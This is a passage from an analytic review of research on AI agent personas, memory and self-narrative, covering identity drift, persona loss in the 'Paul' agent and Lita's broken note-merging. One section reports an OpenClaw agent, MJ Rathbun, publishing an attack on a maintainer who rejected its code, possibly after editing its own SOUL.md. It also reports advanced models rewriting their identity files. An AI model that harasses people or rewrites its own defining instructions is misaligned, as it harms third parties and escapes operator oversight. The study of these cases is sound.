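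The recovered scores correlated with the real ones at .75 on average, from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. When people take a similar questionnaire twice within two weeks, their two sets of scores correlate at about .89. Results were similar when other models wrote or scored the stories. No sentence in the stories came close to the wording of a questionnaire item, so the stories did not simply repeat the questionnaire. When other models had to match each story to one of five anonymous descriptions, two of them chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

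GPT-4.1 was given the traits in its instructions, so this tests how much of that information survives in the stories it writes. Scoring the descriptions directly gave .88, so turning them into stories lost only some of the information. Wigler and colleagues mention that computer scores of real people's life narratives correlate at only about .40 with the tellers' own questionnaires. The results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model writes an assigned personality into a story more plainly than people express theirs. Real people's stories also include events that happened regardless of their traits, such as a father leaving or a baby being born nine weeks early.

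A life story that fits a persona may therefore be a product of the persona. If the tutor wrote about how it learned patience, it might have done so only because its system prompt told it to be patient. Psychologists control for traits because human stories have the same problem, but experimenters can go further with models. They can delete the persona description, leave only the story and see whether the character persists, though Wigler and colleagues did not run that test.

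An agent's character and the story it writes about itself can also shape each other. An agent that writes its story in character and reads it the next day will tend to write in that character again. This would be useful while the agent is behaving well, but if it writes the story after its character has drifted, it will carry the drift into every later conversation in which it reads the story.

### Agents that rewrite their own identity

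In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert. Each agent had a character, ranging from a nurturing teacher to a poisoner for hire. The agents moved around a grid looking for water and died if they ran out. Each had a fixed original profile and a current profile that it could edit. Both profiles listed the agent's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals.

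The agents rated the importance of each memory they saved. When the ratings reached a set total, the software showed the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and prompted it to assess whether it had changed. The software then included the current profile in the agent's input before each later move. Ng and colleagues count any difference between the two profiles as identity drift, whether or not the agent behaves differently.

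Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. Self-deception was the most common subject, with 27 boundaries (24 per cent). Seraveth, a guarded negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a cult leader who treats her followers' devotion as a resource, promised not to use spiritual language to hide a will to power.

These lines read like the lessons that coders look for in human life stories. But the researchers chose the category after seeing the data, and no independent coder has repeated the count. The researchers also list several comparisons they haven't run yet, and without those comparisons the lines have other plausible explanations.

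| Missing comparison | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Agents with no assigned persona | The model's training leads it to write such lines whoever it is playing |
| Agents with plenty of water, or nothing to do | Profiles change just as much without hardship |
| A request to reflect that leaves out the original profile | Seeing two versions of oneself side by side suggests that one ought to have changed |

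The deaths make it even harder to learn how hardship affects identity. In the runs that the researchers break down by water cost, nine of the 25 agents changed their profiles when water cost least, and four did so at each of the higher costs. Agents who died early had less time to collect memories, so this difference may not mean that an easier life changes agents more. Hale, a water trader, died before reflecting in six of his nine runs. In another, he completed no trades but revised his profile five times and came to describe himself as "capable of self-deception".

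How often the agents revised their profiles also depended on a software setting, the total that their importance ratings had to reach first. In a shorter test, Ng and colleagues varied this total. Five agents revised their profiles at the lowest total, two at the middle one and one at the highest. Owen revised his story after his daughter was born, when the old one no longer explained his life. The agents could revise theirs only when the ratings reached the set total, although they assigned the ratings themselves.

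We also can't tell whether the new boundaries changed what the agents did. The simulation doesn't enforce them, so Drusa could make her promise and go on preaching as before. Ng and colleagues warn that a revised boundary isn't evidence of self-knowledge or of a stable change in values, and they propose testing whether it predicts later behaviour. Without that test, the study shows only that a model can write self-critical additions to its own story. It doesn't show that the story makes the model more stable, and if anything, being able to edit the story gives a persona one more way to change.

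### The same facts as a list and as a story

None of the experiments above gives models the same facts both as a list and as a causal story, then compares how consistent the models are across roles. The closest experiment comes from work on playing characters from novels.

In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted such characters to know only what they could have learned in the book. Inspector Lestrade, for example, should not confirm something Sherlock Holmes deduced at Baker Street while Lestrade was elsewhere. The researchers gave each character a memory with three parts: scenes told in the first person by the character, separate facts labelled with who knows them, and examples of how the character speaks and acts in different situations.

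They tested the system on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. Some were about things the character could know, and for the rest, the right response was to decline to answer. They then removed parts of the memory to see what each contributed.

| Memory | Correct answers to what the character could know | Correct refusals of what it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68.1% | 81.2% |
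| Without first-person scenes | 79.6% | 47.0% |
| Without separate facts | 10.8% | 93.1% |
| Without restrictions on who knows which fact | 55.0% | 49.8% |

The characters relied mostly on the facts to answer questions. Without the facts, they refused nearly every question, both those they should have refused and those they should have answered. Without the scenes, they answered more of the questions they should have, but they also claimed to know many things they couldn't have known. First-person scenes seem to help a model keep to one character's point of view better than a plain list of facts does.

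The scenes fall far short of a life story. Each covers a single episode, and the design doesn't require it to include how one episode led to another. Scenes and facts also contain different information, and the system used the scenes to decide which facts to look up, so removing the scenes also disrupted the search.

The examples of behaviour are more relevant to unity across roles. A single profile tends to make Holmes coldly analytical in every scene, although in the first chapter of the first novel he greets Watson in great excitement and is composed a moment later. Tang and colleagues' system chose an example to suit the situation. In paired comparisons, a judge model rated the system's scenes above those of an earlier system, BookWorld, 79 per cent of the time. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

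A fair test of the list against the story would need a measure that doesn't reward an agent simply for acting the same in every role. Suppose an agent works as a tutor, a proofreader and a companion. If researchers only measured how similar its manner was across the three roles, the best score might go to an agent that applied its tutoring rules everywhere and refused to correct a spelling mistake because the writer ought to find it herself. MemDrift's agents made a similar mistake with their users' habits. Researchers should instead score whether the agent keeps a commitment in the roles where it applies and drops it in the others.

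## Two deployed agents whose records were examined

Researchers built most of the agents in those experiments only to test them. An agent in daily use also depends on schedulers, message relays and memory software, any of which can fail unnoticed. In 2026, researchers reviewed the records of two such agents. One was Paul, the agent that lost its persona when its sessions resumed. The other, Lita, wrote notes for a story about itself, but its software never combined them.

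### Why Paul stopped answering as Paul

Paul talked to its user on Discord, a messaging service. The software also sent Paul periodic heartbeats, automated messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing, and Paul answered them with a short acknowledgement code. In February 2026, after a run of heartbeats, the user said hello. The agent replied that it had no way to message the user on Discord and referred to Paul as somebody else. The user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate," and the agent went back to talking as Paul.

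Fraile Navarro first suspected that a long run of automated heartbeat messages might have crowded out the agent's persona. But when he rebuilt the incident and ran it 46 times, sometimes replaying the original conversation word for word, the agent never failed. He then found that the deployed software had left out the persona whenever a session resumed, while his rebuilt version sent it on every turn.

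The main experiment deliberately reproduced this fault. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. Fraile Navarro counted three kinds of failure: sending the user the acknowledgement code, failing to recognise that the user was writing on Discord, and no longer answering as Paul. The 20 sessions that received the persona every turn had none. The table breaks down the 37 failures among the 40 sessions that received it only at the start, with ten sessions in each row.

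| Heartbeats before the greeting | Any failure | No longer answering as Paul | Sent only the acknowledgement code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

One heartbeat was enough to cause failure, and further heartbeats didn't make it more likely, which is evidence against gradual crowding out. The number of heartbeats did affect how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half of the agents sent the user only the code. After fifteen, none did, and more of them explained in full sentences that the message was meant for Paul.

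Twenty sessions without a failure don't prove that the persona is safe whenever the software restates it. If the true failure rate were 14 per cent, about one in twenty sets of 20 sessions would still contain no failures. The contrast with 37 out of 40 is so large that this uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion about what caused the incident, but it would matter to a developer with thousands of users.

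When the software restored the persona for the greeting, all ten agents answered as Paul. In five other conversations, the agent referred to Paul in the third person on a turn without the persona, then spoke as Paul in the first person on the next turn, when the persona was restored.

However, leaving the persona out did not always cause visible trouble. In 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human exchange in which Paul's character was prominent, then dropped the persona from the next turn. None of these agents treated Paul as someone else. Unlike that exchange, a heartbeat comes from a machine and has almost nothing to do with Paul, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

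### Represented and enacted personas

Paul seemed to have recovered in February after the user objected. In the experiment, the objection restored ordinary conversation in only about a third of the failed sessions, and most of those recoveries were superficial. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered who the user was talking to. Only one answered as Paul, and most said they were Claude. All 17 agents that had received the persona throughout answered as Paul, typically adding that Opus 4.5 was "under the hood".

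Fraile Navarro calls a persona *represented* when the model's input contains information about it, and *enacted* when the model speaks as that persona. The recovered agents still represented Paul, since their input included the whole conversation. They replied sensibly and pleasantly, but they used "I" to refer to Claude, not Paul.

In another set of ten sessions without the persona, the greeting didn't mention Paul's name. None of the agents said anything odd, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly. Hearing the name in the earlier sessions had therefore exposed the change of identity but hadn't caused it. This makes the result of the human exchange harder to interpret, because Fraile Navarro scored those 20 sessions for visible signs that the agent had stopped being Paul, and some of those agents might have called themselves Claude if he had asked.

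The figure of 1 in 18 depends partly on how one scores an answer that mentions both names. Under the scoring rules he had registered in advance, three model judges counted anywhere from 6 to 17 of the 17 agents in the comparison group as Paul. He then wrote new rules, based only on whether the agent claimed to be Paul or to be the underlying model, and all three judges scored every answer the same way. Changing the rules afterwards can make a result look better, but the registered rules and judge had already produced a similar gap, of 0 in 18 against 15 in 17.

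Paul's case is roughly the reverse of D.B.'s. D.B. could no longer remember the events of his life but still knew what he was like, while the resumed agent had a record of the events but took them to be someone else's. Strawson's memory of falling out of a boat is a milder case than the agent's, since he never doubts that he is Galen Strawson.

Restating the persona can therefore keep a model in it when a record of the past isn't enough. This supports the explanation that personas fail because instructions are missing, and Natangelo could also take it as support for his view that a model can reread its past without being bound by it. It is weaker evidence about life stories, because a transcript has no plot and Fraile Navarro restored the persona text as a whole, so he couldn't tell whether any account of Paul's past within it did more than the plain instructions.

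It is also unclear whether an agent that said "I'm Claude" was returning to its trained default persona, which is called Claude, or following the instructions left in its system prompt. The prompt still contained more than 27,000 characters from the software, which in the experiments was Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

All of the experiments used one model, one persona and one kind of software. They also compressed the heartbeats in time, so they can't show how a persona holds up over weeks. Three months after the incident, other developers independently reported the same fault in OpenClaw, the software for always-on agents that Paul's system was based on. OpenClaw now restates the persona on every turn by default.

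Users of an affected agent might not have realised what was wrong. Paul's software removed acknowledgement codes from messages before delivering them, and it dropped any reply that contained only a code. It would have dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies in the experiment and delivered another 19 without the code, which was the best clue to the fault.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, found a different gap between having an identity on file and expressing it. They gave GPT-5.6 agents invented identities, each with a "direct parent", the identity that came before it in its lineage. When asked for the parent, the agents named it in all 48 cases. When asked to say in four sentences who they were and where they came from, they named it in only one. But "where you come from" is a vague way to ask for a parent. In a follow-up with eight identities, listing in the question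 the details to include raised the number of complete answers from none to seven. Leaving out a detail nobody clearly asked for is much less serious than Paul's failure, in which the agent took itself for someone else.

### How Lita's self-narrative came apart

Lita was a chat companion with the persona of a child in the last years of primary school. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe how they built it and ran it on Slack for about a month for nine of their colleagues, all IT consultants. They took the idea of a self-narrative from McAdams. Besides storing facts about each user and observations of their habits, Lita kept up to 50 first-person notes on what it had noticed about itself. The software filed these notes under four chapters: self, relationship, values and growth.

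The notes were supposed to develop into something more stable. A new note started with a confidence of .3. If it resembled an older note in the same chapter, the software would raise the older note's confidence by .1 instead of storing the new one. After four such merges, the older note would reach .7 and count as settled. Once a week, another step would condense the notes into a shorter narrative. Each time Lita wrote something, the software put the eight highest-confidence notes into the model's input.

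None of the merging happened. The software counted two notes as similar if they shared at least three words, and it identified words by splitting the text at spaces. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each note as one long word. In the final collection of 50 notes, no two shared a "word". The weekly step also never ran, because no other part of the program called it.

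Lita wrote 184 notes, and every one kept its starting confidence of .3, so the software could rank them only by age. It deleted the oldest note whenever the collection was full. By the end, the first 134 were gone, and the eight that reached the model were the oldest of the remaining 50. Owen, by contrast, can rank the nights by the incubator above a dull week in the warehouse, however long ago they were.

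Even the individual notes are doubtful evidence of a developing self. All but one began with either of two stock phrases that appeared as examples in the prompt. McAdams's interview has a similar weakness, because interviewers ask people to describe their lives in chapters, and the chapters in their answers may come from that request.

The notes, which were Lita's account of itself, were also out of character. Ikeda and Ishikawa had repeatedly told Lita not to be poetic and had given it a list of banned expressions, but they included this persona only in the prompt for its replies, not in the one for its notes. The banned expressions appeared in about 1 per cent of Lita's messages to users and in 17 per cent of its notes. One user complained that Lita was fixated on sound and that its topics became skewed later on. The notes may have contributed by feeding such language back into the conversations,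 but the study didn't test this.

### What Lita's users believed

After the month ended, the nine users rated seven statements about Lita's character. Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the statements from Lita's notes and the first author had revised them, months before anyone discovered that the notes had never merged. Users agreed 72 per cent of the time with the four statements about Lita's tastes and temperament, such as accepting incompleteness, but only 22 per cent of the time with the three about its relations with people. All nine chose one of the first four as the statement that fitted Lita best, and eight chose one of the other three as the worst fit.

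The questionnaire also asked about memory and understanding. Ikeda and Ishikawa compared some of the answers with Lita's logs and code. The middle column gives the average answer as a percentage of the way up the rating scale.

| Claim about Lita | Users' response | What the logs and code show |
|---|---|---|
| It finds unusual meaning in small everyday events | 81% | Not checked |
| It is sensitive to sound and rhythm | 72% | Words about sound appeared in 18% of the messages it initiated and 3.5% of users' messages |
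| It remembered earlier conversations | 67% | It kept all 253 stored facts and retrieved 39 of them more than once |
| It understood the user's interests | 50% | It discarded 296 of its 402 observations about users |
| It feels itself changing and growing through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | None of its notes about itself ever merged |

Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users can judge a claim when the evidence is in Lita's behaviour or in themselves, but not when it is inside the software. A user notices when Lita brings up something from last week, but not when an observation disappears from a file. The software kept 12 of its 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of its 15 about the least talkative, because it stored at most three of each kind and dropped the rest. The most talkative users could have had the most reason to think Lita knew them, even though the software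 was losing the largest share of what it had recorded about them.

People face a version of this problem with each other. Owen's colleagues can see whether he is patient with someone frightened in his care, but they have to take his word that the nights by the incubator led him to become a nurse.

Although the software for growth hadn't run, the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that users rejected the claim about growth because they sensed the fault. Most of them talked to Lita for less than five minutes at a time, and six of the nine described it as someone they didn't really know yet. They might have rejected any claim to a relationship, however well the software worked. The statement about growth was also a sweeping summary of many small notes, and it referred to Lita's conversations with everyone, while each user had seen only their own. Five of the nine neither agreed nor disagreed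 with it. Ikeda and Ishikawa had no version of Lita with working software for comparison, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, they couldn't check whether the users whose observations had disappeared were the ones who felt least understood.

The users did find Lita consistent over time, rating its consistency 72 per cent of the way up the scale. This suggests that a persona can seem steady for a month without an accumulated life story. The instructions the software sent with each reply may have been enough to keep Lita consistent. But short chats give people little chance to spot an inconsistency, and eight of Lita's notes still went into the model's input, so Lita had some self-narrative.

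### Would a repair have given Lita a life story?

Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the 184 notes, with GPT-4o as the judge, to see what a working test for resemblance would have merged. GPT-4o merged only one note when asked whether two notes recorded the same realisation. It merged 47 when asked whether the second note added anything about Lita that the first hadn't already shown, and two notes became settled.

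The second question allows notes about different events to count as the same. For example, a note about a washing machine and one about the thickness of soba broth might both show that Lita has sharp senses. The judge's instructions ruled out looser similarities, such as finding meaning in everyday things, because every note would then have matched every other. Ikeda and Ishikawa think memory software should compare notes by what they imply about the agent.

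However, it is hard to tell whether two notes imply the same thing. Two members of the research team independently judged 100 pairs of notes. One found 36 pairs redundant and the other 24, but both chose only nine of the same pairs, about what chance would produce. With the human judgements as the standard, the estimated share of notes that would have merged rose from 26 per cent to between 38 and 63 per cent. Coders of human life stories can agree closely because they train with a detailed manual, but nobody has yet written one for deciding when an agent has learned something new about itself.

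The replay also kept the notes exactly as the faulty system had produced them. In a working system, each merge would have changed which notes went into the model's input, and so probably what Lita wrote next.

Even if the merging had worked, it would not have been autobiographical reasoning. Combining the washing machine and the soba broth gives one trait with two examples, which provides thematic coherence at best and doesn't explain how Lita came to have the trait. The weekly step might have written a connected narrative, but it never ran, so the deployment can't show whether it would have. Lita is weak evidence against model self-narratives because its users never interacted with an agent that had a working one.

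### Agents that can edit their own identity files

Lita's users could see some of what it had stored but not what had become of the rest. The same problem arises with agents that can rewrite the files that define them. OpenClaw keeps these files as ordinary text. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), one contains the agent's name and avatar, and another, SOUL.md, contains its core truths, personality traits and safety boundaries. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes the standard version of SOUL.md, which tells the agent that it is "becoming someone".

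In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for the Python library Matplotlib. Shambaugh's account, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the agent's SOUL.md. The file included the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. The agent's anonymous operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

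Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an agent. If the agent did act alone, he thinks its character probably came from both the operator's lines in SOUL.md and the agent's own edits. Without a dated history of the file, nobody can tell how much of it the agent changed. The persona may have drifted through repeated editing, or the agent may have acted on a combative persona that its operator wrote. SOUL.md contained rules and attitudes but no past events, so any edits changed the agent's instructions rather than a life story.

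Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, cite this case as their reason for not letting their agents edit SOUL.md. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across four agents with different SOUL.md files, and from 96 to 216 words across four agents with different underlying models.

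Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file has the strongest influence on behaviour, but their comparison is biased toward the file. They designed the four personalities to differ as much as possible, and told one of them to speak rarely. They also started each session with a message telling these agents to follow SOUL.md, whereas they told the agents with different models only to engage with the platform. Each setting had only one agent. In *Is this machine playing?*, by contrast, removing the file had no clear effect on the range of activities agents took up. Forceful instructions in the file may strongly affect how an agent writes but have less influence on what it chooses to do.

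An agent's experiences can also affect its behaviour. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers gave one agent another's memories. The recipient's behaviour changed even though its persona stayed the same. The memories were in the other agent's words, so they may have conveyed some of that agent's character as well as its experiences.

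Agents also differ in how readily they edit descriptions of themselves. In tests described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), less capable models read posts in a Moltbook environment without changing their SOUL.md files, while more advanced models often edited theirs. Agents that started with the strictest safety settings mostly left the file unchanged. The simulated agents in the desert also revised their profiles, but such edits count as a change of character only if they change what the agent does.

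Public posts can't establish that either. Lewis studied the first twelve days of Moltbook, when humans could pose as agents, and looked for accounts that posted faster than a person could. An agent called Dominus posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Dominus also wrote that when it repeats a mistake, its owner asks "how do we make sure you remember this?" and they update its memory files together. The timing is good evidence that software posted Dominus's comments, but it doesn't show that anyone updated the files or that Dominus then stopped making the mistakes. Lita wrote fluently about its own growth even though the software meant to make that growth last wasn't running.

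Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers routinely report how many notes an agent's memory system has written, merged and kept. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a project with similar monitoring. A coding agent worked on one large codebase for eight months, with a lasting memory of documents, transcripts and earlier versions of the code. Its operators added automatic checks of the memory's health, and for ten days they recorded every prompt and every piece of memory that the software inserted. The account comes from the people who built the system and from the agent itself, so it needs an outside check. The memory covers the project's history, which lets the agent continue earlier work but needn't include anything about what kind of agent it has become.
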